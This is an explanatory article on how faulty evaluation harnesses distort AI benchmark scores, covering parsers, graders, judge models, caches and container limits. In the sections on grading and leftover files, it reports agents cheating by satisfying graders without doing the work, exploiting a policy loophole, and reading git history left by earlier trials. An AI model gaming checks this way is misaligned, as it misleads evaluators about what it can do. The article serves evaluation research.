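One test had factual questions about AI, with A and B as the only options. If the parser could not find an answer in the usual form, it fell back on the pattern `\b([A-Z])\b`, which matches any capital letter standing alone as a word. In a response that began "I can determine that...", the parser took the pronoun "I" as the answer, and the grader marked the response wrong.

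The fault affected the products differently. CrewAI typically responded with a single letter, which the parser read correctly. The Agents SDK's responses averaged 765 characters and often triggered the false match. CrewAI therefore appeared to be 48 points better. When Gringras restricted the fallback to the letters A to E, the gap shrank to 15 points. According to Gringras, relying on the single pattern introduced errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the three products.

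The repaired pattern can still misread a response, because a capital A can also be an ordinary word. It would count a response that begins "A language model..." as a choice of option A. Gringras attributes the remaining 15 points to how the responses were formatted.

The other fault was in the prompts. Many BBQ questions do not contain enough information to answer, and the unbiased choice is an option such as "Not answerable". The dataset stores the options separately from the question, and the code for the side test loaded only the question, so the models had no options to choose from. The test recorded that they picked the "unknown" option 0% of the time, across four models and all three products, which looked as if the products had made them far more biased.

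Gringras found both faults by reading the exact prompts and responses alongside the scores, and by comparing how many trials remained after parsing failures. The 0% figure was also implausible because models in the main study chose the "unknown" option in 96.8% of direct trials on such questions. The 48-point gap was less obviously wrong, since different software might well affect a model's accuracy.

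Statistical checks did not reveal the false match. Gringras had repeated the main analysis with many combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers, a method known as a specification curve. This method can show that a conclusion depends on an analytic choice, but it cannot reveal a misread answer if every version starts from the same misread data.

The main harness avoided the problem with "I" because its parser accepted only letters that the benchmark offered as options. The parser also took the last valid answer in a response, which mattered mainly for Llama 4 because that model tends to discuss the options at length before deciding. This rule raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. The rule would fail for a model that keeps discussing options after it has answered, as the invented response about web ports shows.

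Some responses remained unreadable, and Gringras counted these as unsafe in the main analysis. On the multiple-choice tests, the share of unreadable responses from Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.3% with direct requests to 5.7% with map-reduce. The model's safety score fell by 14.7 points with these responses counted as unsafe and by 10.7 points with them excluded. For Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, excluding them turned a 1.6-point loss into a 0.6-point gain. The opposite error can also occur. In the experiment with two formats, five sycophancy trials counted as safe although the parser had failed to extract an answer.

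Gringras built the harness mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and the harness's parsing rules may suit that model's way of writing. The map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded, so the main conclusion does not depend on that model's results. Testing whether the parser scores Opus more favourably than the other models would take a harness built with a different model, as Gringras recommends.

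### Is following the format part of the skill?

A dispute from 2023 shows how easily people mistake a change in format for a loss of ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put its programs between code fences, which are lines of three backticks that make a chat window display the text between them as code. The evaluation treated the fences as part of the program, so even working code failed.

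Many people took the result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had shown a change in the model's behaviour, not a decline in its abilities. They raised a similar objection to the study's mathematics test, which asked whether numbers were prime. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no appeared to have lost its mathematical ability.

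The fall from 52% to 10% still mattered to some users. Software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have stopped working when the code fences appeared, though someone who copied the same program from a chat window would have had no trouble. The model had also failed to follow an explicit instruction.

The strongest defence of strict parsing is that much of the text models produce goes straight into other software, which cannot infer the intended answer. A model that can produce the right answer but not in the requested form is less useful there, and a lenient parser hides that weakness. Lenient parsing can also reward evasion, because if a response names two options without choosing between them, the parser may extract the correct one.

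The defence works when the prompt states the format clearly, the intended use requires that format, and the evaluator presents the score as a measure of both knowledge and format. A test of whether a model can fill in a database automatically meets all three conditions, and its parser should reject whatever the database would reject. The GSM8K score of 23.2% is much harder to defend, because people read it as a measure of mathematical ability, and "$18" is a good answer to a question about money. The cybersecurity benchmarks fail the third condition, since none sets out to measure formatting.

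A legitimate format requirement can still distort comparisons between languages. The Greek version of Qwen3.6 left out the answer line in 24% of its responses to Greek questions but only 3% to English ones. For the Greek version of gpt-oss, the figures were 70% and 5% before the researchers repaired its formatting. These omissions are a real defect, but a strict parser would treat them as wrong answers and make both models look much less knowledgeable in Greek than they are.

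How reliably a model follows a format can also change independently of what it was trained to learn. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The answer line was missing from 10%, 41% and 3% of responses, and accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The second run's logic score also fell sharply, and the missing lines may not explain all of that drop. In another experiment, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, reduced the share of the Qwen model's responses without an answer line from 24% to 2.5%.

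Evaluators can apply a strict and a lenient parser to the same stored outputs and publish both scores, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos do for 18 Greek language tasks. The gap between the scores estimates how many points each model loses to formatting. If the gap is large, someone should read a sample of the rejected responses to find out whether the model ignored the instructions or only made a small formatting change, such as adding a dollar sign.

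## Graders that give the wrong verdict

A grader can reject a good answer or accept a bad one even when the model finishes its answer and the parser extracts it correctly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it recognises only the kinds of success its author anticipated. Models and people cope better with unexpected answers, but people are slow and expensive, and someone has to check a model's verdicts against human ones.

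### Exact comparison

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with the answer key. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from a team at Princeton University, gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. According to Anthropic, the answer key for one question had 96.124991…, and the grader rejected 96.12.

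The Princeton team had tried to allow for small differences. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a further run 19 times out of 20. For three runs, the standard formula is

mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs give 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, then s is 0.1 and the grader accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But if the paper's code involves no chance, all three runs give 96.124991, s is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader was therefore strictest on the papers whose results came out the same every time.

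A looser method searches the response for the correct answer. This tolerates extra words, but it can accept "it is not 42" when the answer is 42, or a response that lists every possibility. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that faults in this kind of matching inflated agents' performance by 5.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

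### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's reported score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. The Princeton team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the causes. Anthropic's account lists rigid grading, some ambiguous tasks and a change of scaffold together, so a reader could easily credit the grading with most of the rise.

The team first ran the model in CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for comparing different companies' models. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the automatic grader scored this combination at 78%. Carlini also found grading problems, and the team checked the responses by hand. They changed eight verdicts from incorrect to correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

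| Scaffold | Automatic grading | After manual checks |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42% | not published |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% |

The team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists more exact scores of 42.22%, 77.78% and 95.5%. Changing the scaffold added 35.6 percentage points, and correcting the grading added 17.7. The first two scores correspond to 19 and 35 correct answers out of 45. Eight more correct answers would make 43, or 95.6%, so removing the ninth task made little difference.

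This split depends on the order of the two changes, because the table has no score for CORE-Agent under corrected grading. If the grader had also rejected eight good answers from CORE-Agent, the two scaffolds would still be about 36 points apart after correction. If all of CORE-Agent's failures were genuine, the gap would be 53 points. The true figure may be nearer 53, since the team says many of the grading errors appeared only with capable agents. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often solved a task by a valid method the team had not anticipated. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to expose such problems.

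The scaffold's effect also varied between models. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1 from 51% to 42%, and the team was unsure why. The scaffolds, like the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, are different setups rather than faults, but the rejected answers were a fault. The leaderboard shows a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so comparing that 95.5% with another entry's score would mix two grading methods.

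### Checking the final state

When an agent's task is to take an action, such as changing a booking, the grader checks the result. In τ-bench (tau-bench), an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, which leaves the database unchanged.

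An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested one that returned only empty responses, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent that could read the rules and talk to the customer scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues classify this as a fault in the tasks, because an unchanged database is the right outcome but an agent can reach it without any skill. The fault can also hide failures elsewhere in the harness. When a hosting service rejected every request from SecEval, GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% was an obvious warning. If a similar failure produced empty responses on τ-bench, the harness could report a plausible score of 38%.

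State checks can also reject successful solutions. Anthropic reports that the grader failed Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. A developer might reasonably want an agent that does not exploit loopholes, but then the task should include that requirement.

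### Test suites that reject working code

SWE-bench gives a model the code and a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, then grades the model's repair with the tests that accompanied the original repair. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed. The others pass before and after the original repair, and are used to check whether the model's repair has broken anything else. The model doesn't see the tests, and its repair has to pass all of them.

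In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

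In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One of these problems involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers created as part of their fix. That name does not appear in the bug report, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.

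In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a repair that fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the bug described and failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be common. Even so, the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the 19.1% left unsolved.

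Such tests can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project being repaired. A model that did not recall it could write an equally good repair and still fail the tests.

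### Test suites that accept broken code

An audit of failed problems cannot find bad solutions that passed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct repair. Incomplete tests like these made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Some benchmarks use fuzz testing, which generates inputs automatically and compares the output of the model's program with that of a reference program. This method catches a mistake only if some input makes the two outputs differ. For example, ReLU, a function common in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the generator produces only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero passes every test. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors, Zhu and colleagues found that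 inadequate fuzz testing inflated the measured rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, they found that an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

Researchers examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven. They also drew up a checklist for benchmark developers. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. An error that large could lead a safety team to conclude that a model is much better at cyberattacks than it is.

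After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's retraction post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

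The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound tasks make up only 70%. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that the tests failed to catch. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. If models had been unable to pass any of the broken tasks, scores would have stopped at 70% and the problem would have been easier to notice.

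### Instructions that contradict the grading

METR is a nonprofit research group that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Some of its tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. For example, the instructions might ask for a program with 90% accuracy when the grader passes only programs above 90%. A model that stops at exactly 90% fails, but a model passes if it ignores the target and keeps improving its program. Anthropic describes this fault and says it penalised models like its own Claude for following the instructions.

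This can make one of two equally capable programmers rank lower because it follows instructions more closely. Anthropic gives a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check a particular folder, the agent has to guess the folder.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete 50% of the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

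METR then reviewed many of that model's failed attempts and identified seven problematic tasks. The broken tasks it found were generally ambiguous or assumed abilities that the agent's setup lacked. Removing the seven raised the estimate by 28% to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. The higher figure was also well within the original margin of error of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR calls this check highly biased because it examined only failures and so could not correct undeserved passes.

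In a later revision, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on, or because its scoring function contained errors. Only 14 of the original tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so a few wrong verdicts on long tasks could noticeably move the estimate for a strong model.

An agent can also cheat by satisfying the grader without doing the work. METR manually changes clear cases of cheating to failures. If it had counted them as successes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon for the later GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at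 the higher figure.

### Keyword rules for refusals

A keyword grader, such as the phrase search that HarmBench replaced, can misclassify refusals because it only checks for listed phrases. The response "I'm sorry you're having trouble. To kill the process, type this command" contains an apology but answers the question. A model can also refuse without using any phrase on the list.

The 500 requests in Gringras's refusal test include 375 harmless ones that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. If the grader mistakes an answer for a refusal, it counts a good response to a harmless request as a failure and a dangerous response to a harmful request as safe.

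Gringras found that replacing the judge model (Gemini 3 Flash) with a keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

According to Gringras, a keyword classifier mistakes agents' wordy reasoning for partial compliance. Scaffolds tend to produce more of this reasoning than direct requests do, so the classifier's error rate differs between the study's conditions. That difference then looks like an effect of the scaffold on safety. If the classifier made the same mistakes in every condition, it would distort the overall measured level of safety more than the comparison between conditions.

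### Judge models

A judge model receives the response, usually with the question and a set of criteria, and writes a verdict. Unlike a keyword rule, it can recognise a refusal in any wording, but its mistakes are harder to predict. The usual way to validate a judge is to have people grade the same responses and count how often they agree with it.

Simple agreement can be very misleading. If 2% of responses are harmful, a useless judge that calls everything harmless agrees with a perfect human grader 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

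κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its overall share of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. For the useless judge, chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is zero. A judge that always matches the human has a kappa of 1.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than simple agreement. A judge's rank shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a good result on one kind of material is weak evidence that the judge will do well on another.

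Two judges already in commercial use were also consistent but biased. Their verdicts had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet they showed severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers influenced which one they preferred. Norman and colleagues found little support for the old worry that judges favour longer answers, though they tested it with only one set of criteria.

Gringras had GPT-5.2 regrade the safety of 200 responses from the main study. The new verdicts matched the original labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79, but the original labels counted 4.5 percentage points more responses as safe. This comparison cannot show which set of labels is more accurate, because two models can make the same mistake. For stronger evidence, Gringras suggests having people regrade responses without seeing the original verdicts.

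A judge can also fail to return a verdict. In Gringras's main study, this happened in 1,001 of about 12,000 refusal trials. Running the judge again recovered 996 of the verdicts, and Gringras excluded the other five trials. A harness that treated missing verdicts as unsafe could have lowered the safety score on this test by as much as eight points.

Anthropic advises evaluators to compare judges closely with human experts and to let a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Anthropic also suggests grading each criterion separately.

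### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the overall rate without finding the individual errors. For a test of harmful outputs, sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

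Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 2% are harmful, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The grader flags 19 of the 20 harmful responses, but also 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The harness reports 68 harmful responses, or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless.

Better sensitivity would not help. Even if the grader caught all 20 harmful responses, the reported rate would be 6.9%. The error comes from false alarms, because there are far more harmless responses to misjudge. The table shows the same grader's reported rate at other true rates.

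| True harmful rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 23.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 77.0% |

Even a perfectly safe model has an expected score of at least 5% with this grader. A model that gives harmful responses 4% of the time looks only about a quarter worse than one that gives them 2% of the time.

Real graders can be less accurate than this. HarmBench's classifier agrees with people 93% of the time. If its sensitivity and specificity were also both 93%, a true rate of 2% would appear as 8.7%.

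Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the estimated true rate is (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 2%. When harm is rare, this estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 94%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 0.9%, and if it were 96%, 3.1%. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to label roughly 1,800 harmless responses. A sample of 200 leaves an uncertainty of three points in either direction, which is too much to distinguish a true rate of 2% from zero.

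The formula also applies to tests of ability, with "correct" in place of "harmful". On CORE-Bench, the automatic grader accepted about 35 of Opus 4.5's 43 good answers, a sensitivity of 81%. The rejected answers lowered the model's score by almost 18 points. At the same sensitivity, an agent with a true accuracy of 20% would lose less than four points. This is another reason such errors can go unnoticed until models become good at a test.

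The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in every condition the evaluator compares. Suppose a model's true harmful rate is 2% both with and without a scaffold, but the grader's specificity is 95% for direct responses and 90% for the longer responses from the scaffold. The harness would report 6.8% without the scaffold and 11.7% with it, so the scaffold would appear to make the model more dangerous. To correct this, the evaluator needs separate error rates for each condition, estimated from responses in that condition that people have labelled. The 200 responses that GPT-5.2 regraded came from Gringras's main study, so Gringras did not subtract the 4.5-point difference between its labels and the original ones from the scores in the experiment with two question formats.

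## Cached responses, leftover files and machine limits

The faults described so far can all occur within a single trial. A harness can also let one trial affect another by reusing a stored response or leaving files behind, and the machine running an agent can stop it before it finishes. In either case, the evaluator counts trials that did not run under the test's stated conditions.

### How a response cache works

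Model calls take time and cost money, so many harnesses offer a response cache, a store of outputs from earlier requests. Before sending a request, the harness combines the request's details into a key. If that key is already in the store, the harness returns the stored output without calling the model. Otherwise it calls the model and stores the new output under that key. The key is usually a hash, a short code computed from a text. Changing any character of the text changes the hash.

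*Caching*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), documents the cache in Inspect, the institute's evaluation library. The cache lets someone rewriting a grader apply each version to the same outputs. It causes problems when two requests that need separate responses share a cache key.

Inspect builds its cache key from the model's name and web address, the full message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the epoch number. An epoch is one pass through the items, so the epoch number distinguishes repeated trials. The table gives an example of what can go wrong when a key lacks one of these parts.

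| Missing from the key | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Model or version | One model gets credit for another model's responses |
| Part of the prompt | A corrected question gets the response to its old wording |
| Generation settings | A run with a higher token limit returns the old truncated outputs |
| Tools | A response written without a calculator stands in for one written with it |
| Trial number | Every repeat of an item returns the same response |

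A model's name may not identify its version. For example, "gpt-5.5" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time. Inspect keeps cached responses for a week by default, so an evaluator who retests the model after an update may get the old version's responses and conclude that nothing has changed. AISI therefore recommends using a dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23".

Model companies also run prompt caches on their own servers. These save the work of reprocessing text that many requests share, but the model still writes a new response each time, so repeated trials remain separate.

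### Incomplete keys in practice

EleutherAI's evaluation library relies more on the user to keep different models' cached responses separate. In the source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, the cache key includes only the request type and its arguments, such as the prompt and generation settings, and not the model. The user chooses the cache file, and anyone who uses the same file for two models will get the first model's responses for both wherever the requests match.

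The harness bypasses the cache when a request has `do_sample` switched on, meaning that the model chooses its words partly at random, because otherwise repeated trials would all return the same response. It checks no other setting, so a request with a temperature of 0.7 and no `do_sample` setting would still use the cache, although the temperature alone is enough to make many hosted models vary their output. The first run would look normal because the harness looks up all the requests before it stores any responses. In the second run, all five trials of an item would return the same cached response.

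lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes two caches in a library for testing models that can process images. The main one bypasses any request with a temperature above zero. It also refuses to store empty responses, so a request that fails once does not keep producing the same blank answer. The other cache finds responses by task name and item number alone, inside a folder for each model and set of tasks. If an evaluator notices that a token limit is cutting off outputs and raises it, this cache returns the same truncated outputs as before. The evaluator might then decide that the limit was not the problem.

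promptfoo, a program for comparing prompts and models, has its cache on by default and stores each repeat separately, so five trials in one run are genuinely different. According to promptfoo's *Caching*, however, running the same evaluation again replays those five responses unless the user turns the cache off. The evaluation software in NVIDIA's *Caching* makes its key from the request data alone. Five identical requests have the same key there, so if the user has allowed reuse, every trial after the first can return the first response.

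Developers have fixed several incomplete cache keys. promptfoo lets users connect their own Python program in place of a model. In August 2024, typpo's *fix: include vars in python provider cache key* added a test's variables to the key for such programs. Before that, two tests with the same prompt but different variables could have shared a response. LiteLLM, a library that connects to many companies' models, builds its key from a list of approved settings. CodSpeed records a fix that added the settings for the Responses API, a newer way of sending requests, to that list.

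AISI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a related fault in how Inspect handled uploaded files. When Inspect sent audio, video or documents to Google's models, it matched them to earlier uploads by content alone, so it could send a file labelled with the wrong type. AISI fixed this in October 2026. The same release fixed a fault that had a similar effect but didn't involve a cache. When Inspect ran several requests at once through its Hugging Face connection, it could use the first request's model and settings for all of them, so someone testing two models side by side could have compared one of them with itself.

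A cache key can also contain too much. An older Inspect release removed the message ID from the key because the ID had stopped the cache from working properly, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. If identical messages have different IDs, the harness treats every request as new, which wastes money but does not distort the score.

There is no changed score in these records, and no known case of a response cache altering a published result. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a table of results does not distinguish reused responses from new ones, and readers usually cannot tell whether a cache was on.

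Evaluators can check whether stored responses caused a wrong score by deleting the cache and running the test again. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a user did this after getting 32.6% accuracy on a language test instead of the expected 46.0%. The second run used a different version of the library but gave the same result for another measure, perplexity, to 14 decimal places, so stored responses were not the cause. The exact match was not suspicious, because perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed text, with no random choice of words.

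### Five trials or one response five times

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each item in a safety test in 10% of independent trials. The evaluator runs five trials per item and reports the share of items with at least one harmful answer. The chance that all five answers are harmless is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the evaluator should find a harmful answer in about 41% of items. If the harness calls the model once per item and reuses that response for the other four trials, the evaluator will find a harmful answer in only about 10% of items.

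For k independent trials, each with probability p of a harmful answer, the share is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the gap grows with the number of trials.

| Trials per item | Items with a harmful answer, independent trials | Items with a harmful answer, one response reused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

The fault does not show in the average rate of harmful answers, which should be about 10% either way, but it makes a measure of consistency too favourable. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so has a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three trials. If the harness reuses one response for all three, the agent appears to succeed in all of them 75% of the time.

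Reuse also makes the error bars too narrow. For 500 independent trials, the standard error of the 10% average is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. With one response per item, only 100 results are independent, and the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3.0 points. A harness that still counts 500 trials will report 1.3 points.

Some evaluators estimate a score's uncertainty by repeating the whole run. If the second run reads all its responses from the first run's cache, the two scores match exactly and the estimated variation is zero. But real agent scores vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature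 zero, so identical scores from repeated agent runs are a warning sign.

### Files left by earlier trials

An agent that repairs a program changes files, installs software and may save its work in git, a tool that records a project's versions. If the harness starts the next trial in the same environment, the agent can find what the previous trial left behind. Anthropic found that in some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history from earlier trials. Anthropic doesn't say how much this affected scores.

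A simple calculation suggests that leftover files could inflate scores by a large amount. Suppose an agent can solve a task from scratch 30% of the time and can always copy a solution left by an earlier trial. The first trial succeeds 30% of the time. The second fails only if both attempts from scratch fail, so it succeeds 51% of the time, and the fifth succeeds 83% of the time. The average over five trials is 61%, about twice the agent's real success rate. More trials normally make a score more reliable, but here they would increase the error.

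Leftover files and processes can also lower scores. Old files can fill a disk, or processes from one trial can use up memory that the next one needs. Several trials may then fail for the same reason, and an evaluator who treats those failures as independent will again report error bars that are too narrow.

The usual solution is to run each trial in a new container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, which the harness deletes afterwards. This works only if trials get different containers. According to its *CHANGELOG.md* (2025), Inspect has raised an error since February 2025 if a task gives its container a fixed name, because fixed names are incompatible with repeated trials. In October 2026, AISI also separated tools' stored data when several agents work at the same time within one trial.

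### The Terminal-Bench memory experiment

A new container can still run out of memory. Container software usually reserves a guaranteed amount of memory for a container and kills the container if its use reaches a hard limit. If the guaranteed amount and the limit are equal, a brief peak in memory use can end a trial that was going well.

Peaks in resource use make it hard to choose a fixed limit. eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured the resources that Claude Code used on 144 software tasks. Fixed allocations either wasted 93% of the reserved capacity or left too little memory, so the system killed agents and destroyed minutes of work that could not be reproduced.

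Anthropic ran into the problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each of its 89 command-line tasks. The company's scores did not match those on the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system had guaranteed each container the recommended amount but never allowed it more, while the service behind the leaderboard let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

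In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than under strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference. The table divides this range at three times the recommended amount.

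| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Fall in errors | Rise in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount to three times as much | 5.8% to 2.1% | 3.7 points | about 2 points |
| Three times as much to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | 1.6 points | almost 4 points |
| Whole range | 5.8% to 0.5% | 5.3 points | 6 points |

In the first row, errors fell by nearly two thirds, but the rise in the success rate was small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic found that most trials that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution.

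Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 of the almost 4 points gained in the second row, even if every trial saved from crashing succeeded. The rest must have come from trials that had not crashed before. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests. An evaluator who tried only the two extremes would have missed this, because a 5.3-point fall in errors seems nearly enough to explain a 6-point rise in successes.

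In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing standard data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects some AI models more than others and could change their ranking.

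The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need less memory. Other Claude models showed the same trend on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

Conditions other than memory can also differ. Anthropic has noticed that success rates change with the time of day, perhaps because its model service responds more slowly when it is busy, though it has not measured this. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

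### When more memory changes the test

Extra memory removes a fault when it lets an agent finish work that the test was meant to allow, such as running a program that briefly exceeds the recommended amount, but it changes the test if the agent can then succeed by a method that the original limit would have ruled out. AISI similarly found that raising limits on agents' computation changed the agents' measured capability and how fast the best models seemed to improve.

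The crash in `bn-fit-modify` could be the fault of either the model or the harness. If the recommended amount is a real constraint, as it would be for software that must run on a small device, the model made a mistake by choosing the large packages. If the amount is only a guess at what the task needs, the harness has stopped a reasonable solution. The error log looks the same in both cases, so the benchmark has to specify whether the amount is a constraint or an estimate.

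Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of machine resources and a separate hard limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

This rule is weak because it is easier to satisfy with fewer trials, when chance can explain larger differences. The rise of about 2 points in the first row could be real, even though the experiment could not distinguish it from zero. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and then run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

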